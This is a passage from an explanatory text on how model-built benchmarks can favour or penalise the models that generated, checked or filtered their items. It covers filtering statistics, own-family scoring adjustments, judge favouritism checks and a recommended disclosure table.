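Tashkovska and colleagues deliberately included Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models that filtered its questions. Gemini, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and InternVL3-78B answered each question without seeing the video, and the team removed every question that at least two models got right. This removed 1,801 of 3,928 questions, or 46%. The filter should counteract any advantage Gemini gets from recognising its own phrasing.

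If four models guess at random among four options, at least two of them will be right 26% of the time. The filter would therefore have removed about 1,000 questions even if no question's wording hinted at its answer. It would also have missed many questions whose wording revealed the answer only to Gemini. If Gemini picks the right answer and the other three models guess, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that all three are wrong and the question stays.

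A more precise filter would apply Ali's four-position rule to the generator alone. The builder would remove a question if the generator, without the video, picks the correct answer in all four positions. This takes four runs per question instead of one.

Blind filters also become outdated. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested legal multiple-choice questions that had passed a filter based on one model. Eleven other models saw only the answer options. Nine scored no better than their habit of choosing certain positions would predict, but two scored higher. The paper's conjecture is that stronger models will find clues that today's filters miss. Two of SOMA's filtering models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, are older than most of the models that took the test.

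It is hard to tell from SOMA's scores whether its filter offset any favouritism. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 34.8%, nine points below the average of the other six closed models. On 101 questions about counting repeated movements, which a person wrote and no model filtered, it was less than two points below them. A penalty from filtering would produce this pattern, but the smaller gap on counting could also have other causes. Counting was hard for all seven models, so their scores were close together, and a score on 101 questions has a standard error of about five points. Even a clear penalty wouldn't show that the filter had cancelled the generator's advantage exactly, because the two effects need not be the same size.

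### Keeping items that a model answers as keyed

A filter that checks keys has the opposite effect, because it keeps the items on which the checking model's answer matches the key. In the earlier screening example, the model matched the key on 825 of 1,000 items, and the builder kept those 825. If the model then took the test and gave the same answers, it would score 100%, compared with 82.5% on the original items.

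The same thing can happen when making an item depends on a model's success. Kamiński and colleagues kept a task in their benchmark only if the exploring model had reached its goal. This guarantees that every task is possible, but it could favour models that succeed and fail on the same things as the exploring models.

The safest rule is to exclude from the main ranking every model that voted on the difficulty of the items or on the answer key. But the best checkers are often the models that readers most want to compare. A builder who needs to rank them can list them separately, or choose the items again for each one without its vote. The second option gives different models different items, which makes their scores harder to compare.

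### Scoring models without their own family's items

A test builder who uses several generator models can also score each model only on the items that other families wrote, then compare the resulting ranking with the original one. In this invented example, model families A, B and C each wrote 100 items, and scores are percentages.

| Test-taker | A's items | B's items | C's items | All items | Without own family's items | Adjusted for difficulty |
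|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **89** | 70 | 60 | 73 | 65 | 70 |
| Model B | 81 | **74** | 61 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Model C | 79 | 69 | **62** | 70 | 74 | 69 |

Model A ranks first when all the items are counted. When each model's score excludes the items its own family wrote, the order reverses and C ranks first. But C leads only because its family wrote the hardest items, which its score now excludes, while A's score excludes the easiest ones.

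One way to correct for this is to compare each pair of models on the items that neither model's family wrote. B beats A by 61 to 60 on C's items, A beats C by 70 to 69 on B's items, and B beats C by 81 to 79 on A's items. The order is therefore B, A, C. A regression on the six scores for other families' items gives the same order. The last column shows its estimate of each model's score on items of average difficulty with no own-family advantage.

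This method makes comparisons less precise. Each pairwise comparison uses only 100 of the 300 items, so if the models' errors correlate at 0.3, a lead has a standard error of about five points. None of the leads in the example would be convincing. The method also doesn't work when a single generator wrote all the items, because no items would be left for scoring that generator's relatives. For those models, the builder needs a second set of items from another family.

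When Kamiński and colleagues removed each model's own-family tasks, the ranking barely changed, though GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third. They didn't adjust for difficulty. Such an adjustment can itself be biased if difficulty is estimated from how many models fail a question, because a family with many models in the panel can make its shared weaknesses look like hard questions. *RankLLM* (2026), which weights questions by estimated difficulty, checked for this. Among 35,550 questions and 30 models, a single family accounted for more than 90% of the estimated difficulty of only 246 questions, none of them among the 1,000 hardest. A less varied panel would be more exposed to this bias.

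Models used as judges may also favour models from their own company. *DistressBench* (2026) measures how well models support people in a crisis, with judges from three companies. The researchers rescored eleven models, leaving out the judge from each model's own company. Removing a lenient judge lowers any model's score, so they compared each change with the change expected from removing that judge. The Anthropic models were within 0.002 of the expected change and the Google models within 0.004, so the researchers found no favouritism. Without this comparison, a lenient judge would have seemed to favour its own company's models.

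### What to disclose

A reader can judge most of these problems without rerunning the test if the builder reports the following.

| What to report | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| Generator and exact version, and which test-takers are related to it | an own-family advantage that looks like ability |
| Source of the keys, and what the generator was free to choose | wrong keys that relatives match, or topics that suit the generator |
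| Checking models, whether they saw the key, and the rule for accepting an item | shared errors that pass the check, and checkers that score well on items they approved |
| Filtering models, the voting rule and how it treats ties | penalties for the models that voted and for their relatives |
| Number of items dropped at each step, and why | a test that has become easier, harder or narrower than its description |
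| Size of the expert audit, how the builder drew the sample, and errors found among agreed and disputed items | wrong keys that every checking model accepted |
| Own-family results, adjusted for difficulty and with a confidence interval | favouritism, or a finding of "no favouritism" from too few items |
| Rankings with and without own-family items | a leading place that depends on who wrote the test |

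Tashkovska and colleagues name SOMA's generator and its four filtering models, state the voting rule and give the number of questions removed. These details let a reader work out how many questions the filter would have removed by chance.

Li also recommends publishing each filtering model's result on every item, including the items that the builder dropped. MMLU-Pro's builders removed questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly, and four of those eight were Llama 2 models. Using stored results for five of the eight, Li found that those five did 1.7 points worse on the remaining questions than models of similar overall accuracy. When Li added 79 models descended from the filtering models to the comparison, 36 pairs clearly changed order, and in each pair the model that fell behind was descended from Llama 2. But people also reviewed the questions after the models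 had filtered them, and the published test doesn't show which questions each step removed, so Li couldn't separate the models' effect from the reviewers'. With the filtering models' original results, anyone could repeat the selection without the Llama 2 models and see which rankings changed.
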